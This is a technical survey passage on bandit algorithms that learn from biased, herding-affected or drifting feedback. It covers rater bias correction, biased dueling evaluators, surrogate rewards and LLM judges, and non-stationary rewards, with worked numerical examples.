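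With d features, any d arms whose feature vectors are linearly independent determine one set of weights that fits their mean rewards exactly. Without noise, every least-squares estimate is a weighted average of these solutions, whatever mix of arms the learner plays. If every solution ranks the best arm first, so does every estimate. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two standard algorithms then have regret of order √T. One is LinUCB, and the other plays the arm with the highest predicted reward but tries a random one with probability 1/√t in round t. Thompson sampling, which draws weights at random from the learner's current beliefs and plays the best arm under them, remains poorly understood when the model is wrong, according to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026).

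The stability can disappear when the model is more flexible. Suppose the learner in the chatbot example also fits a constant, so it can draw any straight line through the ratings. A line through A and C slopes upwards and ranks A first. A line through A and B slopes downwards and predicts a rating of 0.7 for C, even though C is really the worst answer. The learner's choice now depends on how often it has tried each answer.

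A stable choice can also be wrong. If the rewards of Banerjee and Gopalan's two arms were 18 and 20 instead of 20 and 18, the learner would still always prefer the first arm and lose 2 per round, because a single positive feature and positive ratings allow no other preference. In the chatbot example, it chose A because its designers had picked a feature that tracks the true reward. Given the same ratings, it would have chosen A even if B had been the best answer.

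## Estimating a rater's bias and subtracting it

The regret bounds for permanent errors grow with the size of the errors. A learner that knows which ratings share the same error can avoid this by measuring the error and subtracting it, however large it is. To measure the error, the learner has to play options it knows are poor or pay for observations it can trust.

### A constant shift for each group

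Examiners may give lower grades to everyone from a minority group. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, model this with options that belong to one of two known groups. An option's true reward is a weighted sum of its d features, with the same weights in both groups, and

rating = true reward + zω + noise

Here z is +1 in one group and −1 in the other, and the learner doesn't know the bias ω. All options in a group have the same shift, so the learner can safely rank them by their ratings. Comparing options from different groups requires an estimate of ω.

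Suppose ω is −0.1 and there are three applicants:

| Applicant | Features | z | True reward | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | (0, 0) | +1 | 0 | −0.1 |

UCB converges on B and loses 0.1 per round. More ratings of A and B can't correct this, because their two mean ratings depend on three unknowns, the two weights and the bias ω. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 with no bias would produce the same mean ratings. Ratings of applicant C would reveal ω, because C has a value of zero on both features, so C's true reward is zero and C's mean rating equals ω. But each choice of C loses 0.6, and a learner that samples only potentially optimal options soon stops choosing C.

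If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 ratings of C measure the difference between the two groups' shifts with a standard error of 0.05 and add 240 to the regret. If A were only 0.01 better than B, telling them apart equally clearly would take 40,000 ratings and add about 24,000. Choosing B by mistake for a million rounds would add only 10,000, so the learner would do better not to measure the bias so precisely.

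### Fair Phased Elimination

The algorithm of Gaucher and colleagues works in phases, and each phase halves the permitted error ε:

1. Within each group, the learner samples the remaining options until it knows their mean ratings to within ε. It drops any option more than 3ε below the best in its group.
2. It estimates ω to within ε. It can use any option for this, including those it has dropped, and it chooses the mix with the lowest estimated regret.
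3. It subtracts the bias and compares the best options of the two groups. If one leads by at least 4ε, the learner drops the other group and no longer needs ω.
4. If both groups remain when ε reaches (κ·log(T)/T)^(1/3), the learner stops estimating the bias and plays the best-looking option in all remaining rounds. Here κ is the estimated regret from measuring ω with a variance of 1.

The stopping rule balances two losses. Measuring the bias to within ε takes about 1/ε² plays of poor options, while stopping at ε risks losing about ε in each remaining round, or εT in total. Both losses equal T^(2/3) when ε = T^(−1/3). Over a million rounds that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the usual √T rate, ignoring constants. Gaucher and colleagues prove that for some sets of options with at least two features, no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) by more than a logarithmic factor. The constant in their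 proof is small, so over a million rounds it guarantees a loss of at least only about 460.

The worst-case regret bound is larger when the features nearly reveal the group. The bound contains a factor κ\*^(1/3), where κ\* is roughly the number of samples needed to estimate ω with a variance of 1. If no weighted sum of the features is positive for every option in one group and negative for every option in the other, κ\* is 1. If such a sum exists and its smallest absolute value is half its largest, κ\* is at least 9 and the factor is at least 2.1. If the smallest is 90% of the largest, κ\* is at least 361 and the factor is at least 7.1. If the sum has the same absolute value for every option, it duplicates the group label, and no amount of data can separate the bias from the effect of the features.

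The extra cost disappears when one group is clearly better. For a fixed problem with a single best option, the regret is of order

max(d/Δ, κ/D²) · log(T)

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is the gap between the best options of the two groups. With ten features and Δ = 0.01, the first term is 1,000. If κ is 1 and D is 0.5, the second term is only 4, and the problem is no harder than an ordinary linear bandit. At D = 0.02 the second term is 2,500, so the cost of measuring the bias dominates. The value of κ itself is small if playing good options is enough to reveal the bias.

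None of these bounds contains ω, so they are the same for a bias of 5 as for a bias of 0.05. A shift that affects all options equally in a given round is even easier to remove. *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (2021) converts ratings into comparisons, which cancels the shift, and proves sublinear regret even if the shift is unbounded.

Gaucher and colleagues' method assumes that the features account for every real difference between the groups. If the ratings in the table were accurate, the learner would still attribute C's −0.1 to bias, correct the other two ratings and choose A, losing 0.1 per round. The method also assumes that the shift is the same throughout a group. If an examiner is harsher on some members than on others, even the ranking within the group is unreliable.

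### Evaluators who report the wrong winner

Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, estimate a different kind of bias. Each evaluator has a number η, the probability of reporting the true winner of a comparison. If option i truly wins against option j with probability p, the evaluator reports a win for i with probability

ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p) = ½ + ½(2η − 1)(2p − 1)

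The table shows the result for p = 0.6.

| η | Reported wins for the better option | Comparisons needed, relative to η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 56% | about 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 52% | about 25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | no number suffices |
| 0.2 | 44% | about 2.8 |

An evaluator with η = 0.2 is as informative as one with η = 0.8, because a learner that knows η can reverse the verdicts.

When the learner knows every η, it solves the formula for p by least squares. Evaluators close to a coin flip get almost no weight, and evaluators who are usually wrong get negative weight. The learner then plays the two options with the highest upper bounds on their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is its average probability of beating another option, and regret is the shortfall in this score. Total regret is of order √(T·log T)/Γ, ignoring factors that don't depend on T or Γ, where Γ is the average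 of (2η − 1)². If every η is 0.8, Γ is 0.36, and if every η is 0.6, Γ is 0.04.

When the learner doesn't know η, Tang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two estimates. It estimates each η from how well the evaluator's verdicts agree with the current estimates of the win probabilities, then uses the new η values to update those probabilities. The regret bound has the same form plus an error term, which grows whenever the approximate confidence intervals cover the truth less often than they should. Regret is therefore sublinear only if this shortfall fades over time.

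The labels determine only the products (2η − 1)(2p − 1), which stay the same if every η becomes 1 − η and every p becomes 1 − p. The labels alone therefore can't distinguish a panel that is usually right about one ranking from a panel that is usually wrong about the reverse ranking. To tell them apart, the learner needs outside information, such as knowing that most evaluators are right more often than wrong. If that is false, the learner can settle on the worst option. The overall scale of the η values is also unknown, but it doesn't affect the order of the Borda scores.

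In experiments, Tang and colleagues' algorithms reduced regret by up to 86.9% compared with the baselines. The benefit was larger when the evaluators were more biased and the options were more alike. If every evaluator has an η well above one half, the better option already wins most of its reported comparisons, so the correction helps less.

The model also assumes that an evaluator's η is the same for every pair. It does not cover a preference for particular options, such as answers in a familiar format, and the correction can amplify the error such a preference causes. With η = 0.8, solving for p divides deviations from one half by 0.6, so a preference that adds three percentage points to an option's reported win rate adds five to its estimated win probability.

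### Machine judges as biased raters

Language models can rate answers much more cheaply than experts can. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that these machine judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, often the first, and to favour longer answers even when those are no better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases and found an overall rate of 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% to 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, three stronger models from early 2025. Yang, Hou and Yang found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) that asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much when its errors are correlated.

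As with human raters, the harm comes from biases that differ between arms. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a judge that rewards conservative phrasing and so overrates any system that writes that way. A company choosing between systems can measure the judge's errors if it also has trusted labels for some of the same answers.

### Correcting surrogate rewards

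Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, use cheap predictions to make a small number of trusted observations more precise. A surrogate reward is a model's prediction of the true reward. Before the bandit problem starts, the learner has a pool of N surrogate rewards for each arm. Each time it plays an arm, it sees both the true reward and the surrogate reward for that play. After n plays, their algorithm, MLA-UCB, estimates the arm's mean as

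(average true reward) − λ · (average surrogate in these plays − average surrogate in the pool)

Suppose an arm is a language model that has answered 70% of 100 questions correctly. A cheaper model, used as the surrogate, got 60% of the same questions right but 55% of a large pool of questions, so the 100 questions were probably easier than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls by half of that 5-point gap, from 70% to 67.5%. A constant bias in the surrogate has no effect, because it shifts both surrogate averages equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

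The algorithm estimates λ from the data. It is the slope in a regression of true rewards on surrogate rewards, multiplied by N/(n + N). A surrogate unrelated to the true reward gets a λ near zero and does little harm. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards for a given arm, a large enough pool reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times its original value. MLA-UCB works like UCB, but with a confidence radius based on this smaller variance. For small gaps, its regret is about 1 − ρ² times that of ordinary UCB, and no algorithm with reliably low regret can do better in the long run.

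The surrogate doesn't need to rank the arms correctly to reduce regret. In one simulation with five arms, the best arm had the lowest average surrogate reward, and regret still fell roughly in proportion to ρ². A predictor that gives every arm the same score within a case also helps, because it can distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

The reduction in regret can be modest in practice. Ji, Pan and colleagues tested the method on choosing among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer exam questions, using Llama 3.1 70B's answers as the surrogate. The average ρ² was 0.146, and regret fell roughly in proportion. In a test on recommending videos, ρ² was 0.073.

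Unlike the algorithm for biased old data described earlier, MLA-UCB needs no known limit on the bias, but the pool must resemble the cases that arise during learning. If the pool's questions are easier and its surrogate average is 0.1 too high, a λ of 0.5 makes the estimate 0.05 too high. Because of the factor N/(n + N), this error becomes small only when an arm's trusted observations outnumber its pool. If the error makes the best arm look worse than another, the learner may play the best arm too rarely to correct the estimate.

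The main proof also assumes that the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution. A version for batches of plays drops this assumption, but its theorem requires batches of at least 18,000 plays for a thousand rounds. In simulations, batches of 100 were enough to reduce regret.

### Paying for trusted labels

MLA-UCB receives a true reward after every play, which is unrealistic if each one takes an expert's time. Experts spend less time if a machine judge scores every case and people audit only some of them. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* proves that if people audit the cases where the judge is unsure, a plain average of those audits can stay biased even with unlimited audits.

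For example, suppose a judge is unsure about 20% of a system's answers and sure about the rest. Half of the unsure answers and 90% of the others are correct, so the system's true accuracy is 82%. If people audit all the unsure answers and a random tenth of the others, only 61% of the audited answers are correct. The standard remedy is to weight each audited answer by one over its probability of being audited, which gives 82% on average. This requires knowing those probabilities and giving every answer some chance of an audit.

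With random audits of this kind, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but not wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this by shifting all the judges' scores upwards, making their errors highly correlated, and making every judge fail on the same 8% of cases. The method kept its statistical guarantees in all three tests and needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

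*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) estimates that when the squared correlation ρ² between judge and human ratings is 0.4, adding the judge's scores helps as much as having about 1.5 times as many human labels. The formula for MLA-UCB gives an upper limit on this multiplier of 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.67 for the same correlation. A judge's ratings must therefore correlate strongly with human ratings before they can replace many human labels.

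*Beyond Static Bias* (2026) models a cheap judge that improves as it receives trusted feedback but keeps a residual bias on each arm, so the learner still needs trusted observations to compare arms with similar expected rewards.

All these corrections treat the trusted label as the true reward. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates by taking human preferences as the correct answers, and the video test of MLA-UCB uses the fraction of a video that users watch as the true reward. If people prefer confident wrong answers, a perfect correction reproduces that preference. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings remain the standard in areas such as safety and mental health, where evaluation involves normative judgement. Corrected ratings in those areas can be only as accurate as the experts'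 ratings.

### Surrogate rewards for choosing among language models

MLA-UCB uses a surrogate only to refine the estimate for the arm it played. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) also uses surrogates for arms the learner didn't play. For each query, the learner picks one of K language models and receives a reward for accuracy minus a penalty for cost. A predictor trained on past results then supplies surrogate rewards for m other models. The theory assumes that each surrogate equals the true mean reward plus a fixed bias for that model and noise of size at most ε.

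Their pooled learner, CABS-C, estimates each model's bias from the average difference between its surrogate rewards and its predicted rewards. It subtracts this bias and fits one reward model to the corrected surrogates and the true rewards together. With d features, the regret is of order

√(dKT/(m + 1)) + ε·K·√(T/(m + 1))

up to logarithms. The size of the fixed biases doesn't appear in the bound. For 40 models, ten features, three surrogates per round and a million rounds, the bound is 12,000 at ε = 0.1 and 22,000 at ε = 0.6. A learner that uses only true rewards has a bound of 20,000, so noisy surrogates can do more harm than good.

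The bias estimate also depends on a steady supply of true rewards. If the learner had only surrogates for some model, it could pick any value for the bias, fit its predictions to the corrected surrogates, and find that the average difference between the surrogates and its predictions matched that value. The proof therefore assumes a minimum probability of choosing each model.

A second algorithm, CABS-D, runs CABS-C alongside a learner that uses only true rewards, and shifts weight towards whichever appears to have the lower loss. Sridhar and colleagues prove a bound equal to the smaller of the two learners' bounds, up to logarithmic factors. However, the algorithm as written scores CABS-C with uncorrected surrogate rewards. If these are 0.2 too high for every model, CABS-C's loss per round appears 0.2 lower than it is, and CABS-D can give CABS-C more weight even when it performs worse. To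 protect against bad surrogates, CABS-D must score both learners on true rewards or on properly corrected surrogates.

CABS-D nevertheless earned an average reward about 7.0%, 2.3% and 0.8% higher than the strongest competing online learners on three benchmarks. It also beat CABS-C throughout with linear models. The results with neural networks were mixed, and CABS-C had lower regret on one benchmark where accuracy mattered most, at 0.194 per query against 0.207 for CABS-D.

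Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's errors depend on the query, which violates their assumption of a fixed bias. A predictor might overrate a model by 0.2 on mathematics questions and underrate it by 0.2 on legal ones. If the two types of question are equally common, the estimated bias is zero and the correction changes nothing, even though the predicted reward is wrong by 0.2 on every query. Separate corrections for the two subjects would remove this error, but each would need its own trusted rewards, and the designers would have to know that the error depends on the subject.

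## Ratings that depend on earlier choices and ratings

A learner can measure a bias and subtract it only if the bias doesn't change in between. On many websites it does change, because users see earlier ratings before they give their own, and experiments suggest that they tend to rate similarly. The learner then influences how the bias changes, since it decides which arms collect ratings. Whether it can still find the best arm depends on how much each rating still reflects the user's own experience.

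### Users who follow the average rating

*Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) studies a platform that recommends one option to a user each round. The user has a good experience with probability θ, the option's true quality. The platform sees only whether the user's rating is positive or negative, but regret is calculated from the experiences. In one of the paper's two models, a rating is positive with probability F(θ, ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the option's past ratings that were positive.

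When an option with t ratings receives a new rating X, which is 0 or 1, its average becomes

ρ(t+1) = ρ(t) − [ρ(t) − X] / (t + 1)

The expected value of X is F(θ, ρ(t)), so the average moves by −[ρ(t) − F(θ, ρ(t))]/(t + 1), plus noise. Tang and Ho recognise this as stochastic gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by taking small, noisy steps down its slope. The slope here is ρ − F(θ, ρ). The steps shrink as ratings accumulate, and the average settles where the slope is zero.

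In the linear version, F = w₁θ + w₂ρ, where the two weights add up to 1. The slope is then

ρ − w₁θ − w₂ρ = w₁(ρ − θ)

If w₁ is positive, the average tends to fall when it is above the true quality θ and rise when it is below, so it settles at θ. If w₁ is zero, the slope is zero everywhere, so nothing corrects an early error. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, give the example of a good product whose first rating is one star. If users only copy earlier ratings, every later rating is one star too.

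A small w₁ makes the correction very slow, because the expected error shrinks roughly as t^(−w₁). Suppose the true quality is 0.6 and the first rating is positive, so the average starts 0.4 too high. With w₁ = 0.5, the expected error is about 0.045 after 100 ratings. With w₁ = 0.1, it is still about 0.1 after a million ratings. A website can speed up the correction by displaying an average that gives recent ratings more weight. If each rating's weight is proportional to its position in the sequence, the error of 0.1 falls to about 0.03. Xie and colleagues fitted a similar model to ratings from Amazon and TripAdvisor, and estimated that suitable weights would speed up convergence by 41% and 62%.

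F does not have to be linear, but in a linear example with F(θ, ρ) = 0.5θ + 0.3ρ + 0.2, an option with a quality of 0.6 settles at an average rating of about 0.71. A learner that knows F can solve F(θ, ρ) = ρ for θ and recover 0.6. Tang and Ho's algorithm, Avg-UCB, solves this equation for every arm and then adds a confidence radius, as UCB does. They suggest learning F through market research that compares users' real experiences with their reports, so the method needs some trusted observations.

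Avg-UCB has sublinear regret if F changes by less than the average rating does when that average moves. In the linear version, the bound for each worse arm is of order

log(T)^k / Δ^(2k−1), where k is the larger of 1 and 1/(2w₁)

Ignoring constants, for a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 138 at w₁ = 0.5 and about 191,000 at w₁ = 0.25. The second figure is more than the 100,000 a learner would lose by always choosing the worse arm.

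Much of this regret comes from relying on the average. A learner that knows the weights can instead correct each rating as it arrives, by subtracting w₂ρ and dividing by w₁. The corrected rating has mean θ whatever the earlier ratings were, and its noise is at most 1/w₁ times the largest possible noise in an honest rating. UCB with a radius 1/w₁ times as wide then has regret of about log(T)/(w₁²Δ), or 2,200 at w₁ = 0.25.

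*Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models how earlier ratings influence later ones. Each rating is α times the option's historical rating, plus 1 − α times its true reward, plus noise, and the learner does not know α. The regret bound is the usual d√T divided by 1 − α, plus a term for the error in estimating α. With α = 0.9, the first term is ten times as large as it would be without herding. Regret is linear if the learner cannot estimate α.

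### Users who also consider the number of ratings

An average of 4.8 stars from a thousand people is more persuasive than the same average from two. In Tang and Ho's other model, users treat each earlier rating as one piece of evidence and their own experience as m pieces. After n ratings with average ρ, the next one is positive with probability

(mθ + nρ) / (m + n)

This is still a weighted average of the true quality and the earlier ratings, but the weight on quality is now m/(m + n), which falls towards zero as ratings accumulate.

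Early ratings can therefore have a permanent effect. The table shows possible outcomes of the first three ratings of an option with quality 0.6, when m = 2.

| Positive ratings among the first three | Probability if users were honest | Probability with herding | Chance that the fourth is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 35% | 84% |
| 2 | 43% | 26% | 64% |
| 1 | 29% | 22% | 44% |
| 0 | 6% | 17% | 24% |

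The last column also gives the expected long-run average. An option that starts with three negative ratings will end up with 24% positive ratings on average, although 60% of its users have a good experience.

Tang and Ho prove that the average converges to a random value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters mθ and m(1 − θ). This distribution has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(m + 1). With m = 2, the average for an option of quality 0.5 is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and it ends up higher than the average for an option of quality 0.6 in 40% of cases. Even with m = 100, this happens about 8% of the time.

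The individual ratings don't help either. The information that a rating carries about θ is roughly proportional to the square of the weight on quality. With m = 2, that weight is 18% for the tenth rating and 0.2% for the thousandth. The squares add up to a finite number, so even an infinite sequence of ratings carries limited information. For m = 2 and a quality of 0.5, the whole sequence carries only about as much information as 3.3 honest ratings, and for large m it carries about as much as m honest ratings.

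Tang and Ho use this limit to prove that no algorithm has sublinear regret. For the example with m = 2, the two-world argument gives a lower bound on regret. In one world the first arm has a quality of 0.6 and the second 0.5, and in the other the qualities are swapped. Even with unlimited ratings of both arms, the best rule is to pick the arm with the higher average, which is wrong 40% of the time. Any learner, even one that knows m, therefore loses at least 0.04 per round in one of the worlds, or 40,000 over a million rounds.

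The cause is the vanishing weight on quality, not the number of ratings itself. Xie and colleagues prove that the average still converges to the truth when herding grows stronger with every rating, as long as the weight on earlier ratings stays below a fixed bound less than 1. For example, the weight could rise towards 0.8. Under the same condition, a finite number of fake ratings doesn't change the value the average converges to.

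Tang and Ho also apply their result to policing. Suppose officers stop more people in areas with many reported crimes, and so report more crimes there. If their reports follow this second model, the police cannot work out the true crime rates from the reports and may keep sending patrols to the wrong areas.

### Hiding earlier ratings from some users

A platform can avoid the problem by hiding earlier ratings from some users. Tang and Ho propose hiding them from the first T^α users, where α is between 0 and 1. The learner runs UCB on these users' ratings, then picks the arm it played most often and recommends it to everyone else, with its ratings visible. It does not use the later ratings, so herding does not affect its choice.

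The theorem gives a worst-case regret of order T^(1−α/2), ignoring logarithms and the number of arms. Over a million rounds, hiding the ratings from 1,000 users gives a bound of about 31,600, and hiding them from 10,000 gives about 10,000. Tang and Ho's summary of the theorem gives different rates, which are too low when α is below two thirds.

The method assumes that users rate honestly when they see no earlier ratings. But users who have read reviews on another website, or who trust a famous brand, may still be biased, and the learner would then commit to whichever arm they overrated. Tang and Ho call the method a toy example and leave more realistic models of user behaviour to future work.

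### Ratings that rise with an arm's share of past choices

In the hiring model of Faw and colleagues, the shift depends on what the learner chose before, and not on earlier ratings. The mean rating of arm i is

μ(i) · f(share of arm i)

where the share is the group's fraction of the hiring committee, including its initial members. The function f is the same for all groups. It never decreases as the share grows, and it has no sudden jumps.

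Suppose two groups have true means of 0.6 and 0.4, and f equals the share itself. If each group makes up half of the committee, their mean ratings are 0.30 and 0.20, which is the right order. Once the worse group's share passes 60%, its mean rating is higher than the better group's. A learner that follows the ratings then hires more people from the worse group, which raises that group's share and ratings and lowers the other's.

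Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can have linear regret, using an example with true means of 0.9 and 0.8. The initial committee has ten members from the better group and about two million from the worse one. They compare this hiring problem with an ordinary bandit problem in which the better group's mean rating is fixed at about 0.007 and the worse group's at about 0.79. UCB soon stops choosing the low-rated group in the ordinary problem. In the hiring problem, the ratings start even further apart and stay that way as long as UCB rarely chooses the better group. With a probability of at least 99%, UCB chooses the worse group in at least 99% of rounds. Its regret is at least 0.098 per round, out of a maximum of 0.1.

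With yes-or-no ratings, expected regret is linear for any fixed initial committee, even one that favours the better group. There is some chance that the worse group gets only good ratings early on and the better group only bad ones. If this lasts long enough, the shares become as unequal as in the example.

They also simulated the case with means of 0.4 and 0.6 over 20,000 rounds. The better group started with ten members and the worse one with between 1 and 200. They ran UCB and two algorithms for adversarial bandits, EXP3 and EXP3-IX, 50 or 60 times per setting (the paper gives both numbers). They measured how often each algorithm chose the worse group in more than half of the rounds, which means a regret of at least 2,000. When the worse group had a large initial majority, all three algorithms usually chose it most of the time. In some runs they did so even when the better group had the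 initial majority.

### Dividing out a known bias

If the learner knows f and the initial committee, it can divide each rating by the current factor. The corrected rating has the right mean, but dividing by 0.1 multiplies the variance of the noise by 100. UCB rarely plays an arm that looks bad, which shrinks the arm's share and makes each later rating less informative about its true value.

Faw and colleagues tested this with the same true means of 0.4 and 0.6, over 200,000 rounds and 40 runs. They used UCB-V, a version of UCB that accounts for the variance of the ratings. With corrected ratings, it played the worse arm far more often than with true rewards. The number of these plays probably grew faster than log(T), though the authors say it isn't possible to tell from the graph whether it grew as √T.

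### Playing the surviving arms in turn

An elimination algorithm avoids both problems without knowing f. It plays all surviving arms in turn, so their shares become nearly equal, as do the factors that multiply their true means. A common factor preserves the order of the arms, so the learner can compare their ratings directly. If the initial committee has 100 members from the worse group (mean 0.4) and ten from the better one (mean 0.6), the ratings put the two groups in the right order after about 170 hires from each.

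In phase r, the algorithm plays each surviving arm a number of times proportional to 4^r·log(T), then drops any arm whose average for that phase is more than 2^(−r) below the best. It ignores ratings from earlier phases, when the shares were less equal. Faw and colleagues show that the error from the remaining inequality is of order 4^(−r), up to a factor that becomes small over a long enough horizon. This error is well below the 2^(−r) threshold for dropping an arm.

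With K arms in play, each has a share of about 1/K, so the ratings show only a fraction f(1/K) of each true gap. The regret is of order

f(1/(15K))^(−2) · Σ log(T)/Δ(a)

When f equals the share, this is about K² times the usual regret, ignoring constants. If f never falls below one half, the regret is at most four times the usual bound.

Most of the increase is unavoidable. For gaps of similar size, the paper proves a lower bound of the same form, with f(1/(15K)) replaced by f at a share of order log(K)/K. When f equals the share, this lower bound is about (K/log K)² times the usual regret. For ten arms, the factor is about 100 in the upper bound and 19 in the lower bound, again ignoring constants. The lower bound applies even to a learner that knows f and the initial committee. At any time, at least half of the arms have a share of 2/K or less, so their ratings carry little information.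 A learner can raise an arm's share only by playing it more, which adds regret if the arm is bad and lowers the shares of the others.

The guarantee for elimination requires a long horizon if the initial committee is unbalanced. For the committee of two million used in the proof about UCB, the required number of rounds has more than 200,000 digits. In simulations with a fixed horizon, elimination failed once the initial imbalance was large enough. The learner must also know the horizon in advance. The usual way to handle an unknown horizon is to restart the algorithm with longer and longer horizons, but this doesn't work here because a restart doesn't reset the committee.

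Faw and colleagues mention two other limitations. The committee in their model includes everyone ever hired, whereas real committees have a limited size. The model also assumes that some groups are better than others on average, which may be reasonable for groups defined by skills but is problematic for groups defined by sex or ethnicity.

### Which feedback loops a learner can undo

In both of Tang and Ho's models, playing an arm adds a rating to that arm's history and doesn't change the other arms' histories. If users consider only the average rating, the learner can keep playing the arm and each new rating will be as informative as the last. If they also consider the number of ratings, every play makes the next rating of that arm less informative, and the learner cannot reverse this while the history remains visible. In the hiring model, playing an arm makes its ratings more informative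 and those of the other arms less informative. The learner can reverse this by playing the other arms, which is why playing the arms in turn works.

Tang and Ho's problem therefore becomes unsolvable when the weight on the user's own experience changes from a fixed w₁ to m/(m + n). With a fixed w₁ of 0.1, each rating gives about a hundredth as much information as an honest one, but the learner can collect as many ratings as it needs.

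A different change, letting each group have its own unknown f, makes the hiring problem unsolvable. Ratings depend only on the product of a group's true mean and its factor. A group with a mean of 0.6 and a factor of 0.4 gets the same mean rating, 0.24, as a group with a mean of 0.4 and a factor of 0.6. If the two factors keep this 2:3 ratio at every share, no pattern of choices can separate bias from value.

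*Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for recommendations. Users are more likely to select an item if it is good or popular, and the effect of popularity grows with past selections up to a limit that differs between items. Once every item has reached its limit, the platform can't tell whether users select an item for its quality or its popularity. Every algorithm then has linear regret on some problem. Sublinear regret is possible if the effects of quality and popularity vary in sufficiently different ways across users.

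A person's own beliefs can create the same kind of loop. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model someone with confirmation bias who chooses arms by Thompson sampling. The more confident this person becomes in an arm, the more often they mistake its failures for successes. In one simulation with four arms, the person initially favoured one of the worse arms. After seven apparent successes in a row on that arm, they would notice only 1% of its failures. By round 1,000, the average regret was 17 times that of an unbiased person. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person has a positive probability of choosing a worse arm forever, because the chance of noticing a failure shrinks so fast that they may never notice one.

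## Ratings that drift over time

Ratings can also drift regardless of what the learner does. Products improve, tastes change, raters get better with practice, and average scores on some platforms gradually rise. Bandit algorithms can adapt to these changes by discarding old ratings or giving them less weight, but they should do this only if the true reward has changed.

### How fast to forget

When rewards change, different arms can be best at different times. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) therefore measures regret against the best arm in each round. It assumes that the largest change in any arm's mean from one round to the next, summed over all rounds, is at most a variation budget V. With a budget of 1, an arm's mean can climb slowly from 0 to 1 or jump by 0.5 twice.

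They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

For ten arms, a million rounds and V = 1, the regret is about 21,500, ignoring constants, compared with about 3,200 for fixed rewards. If V grows in proportion to T, the regret does too.

Restarting an ordinary bandit algorithm every τ rounds is enough to reach this rate. Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove this in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* by adding up two losses. The first occurs because ratings go out of date within each block of τ rounds, and it totals about τV. The second occurs because the learner starts over at each restart, and it is √(Kτ) per block, or T·√(K/τ) in total. The two losses are equal at τ = K^(1/3)·(T/V)^(2/3). In the example, that means blocks of about 21,500 rounds, or 46 restarts.

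The lower bound uses blocks of the same length. In each block, one randomly chosen arm is better than the rest by √(K/τ), or about 0.02. This gap is too small to identify the arm reliably before the block ends, and knowing the best arm of one block doesn't help in the next.

A sliding window avoids sudden restarts by using only the most recent ratings. Discounting keeps all ratings but multiplies their weight by a factor γ below 1 in every round. Wei and Srivastava prove that windows achieve the same rate as restarts and that discounting nearly achieves it. All three methods require a known V to set how quickly they drop or discount old ratings.

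If the rewards change abruptly and stay fixed in between, one can count the changes instead. With N stretches of fixed rewards, the best possible regret is of order √(KNT), or 10,000 for ten stretches in the example. This measure suits a few large changes but is useless for gradual drift, where the rewards change in every round and N equals T.

Forgetting also requires the learner to keep trying arms that looked bad, because one of them can become the best without any change in the ratings of the arm the learner is playing. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that this adds regret even when ratings have no noise. For ten arms (K = 10), a million rounds (T = 1,000,000) and V = 1, the regret without noise is still of order 3,200. Any single algorithm that doesn't know V has even higher regret in some noise-free problems, exceeding that of an algorithm that knows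 V by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4), which is about 18 in this example.

### Drifting comparisons

Similar rates hold for dueling bandits. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, also run two bandit algorithms against each other, but keep every arm's weight high enough to recover. With at most S stretches between changes of the best arm, the regret is of order √(SKT) if the learner knows S and S·√(KT) if it doesn't. For ten arms, ten stretches and a million rounds, these expressions come to 10,000 and about 31,600, respectively. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, were the first to achieve a near-optimal rate in T and S without knowing S.

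In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) show that a learner can't, in general, ignore changes that do little harm and incur regret only for significant ones, after which no arm is still safe to play. In their counterexample, a coin flip in each round decides whether arm 1 is certain to beat arm 3 or arm 3 is certain to beat arm 1. Arm 2 loses to the current winner by only a tiny margin, so playing it throughout would add almost no regret. But over many rounds every comparison looks like a coin flip, so the learner can't tell which arm is safe. Its regret over T rounds is at least T/8 in one of several environments that look identical.

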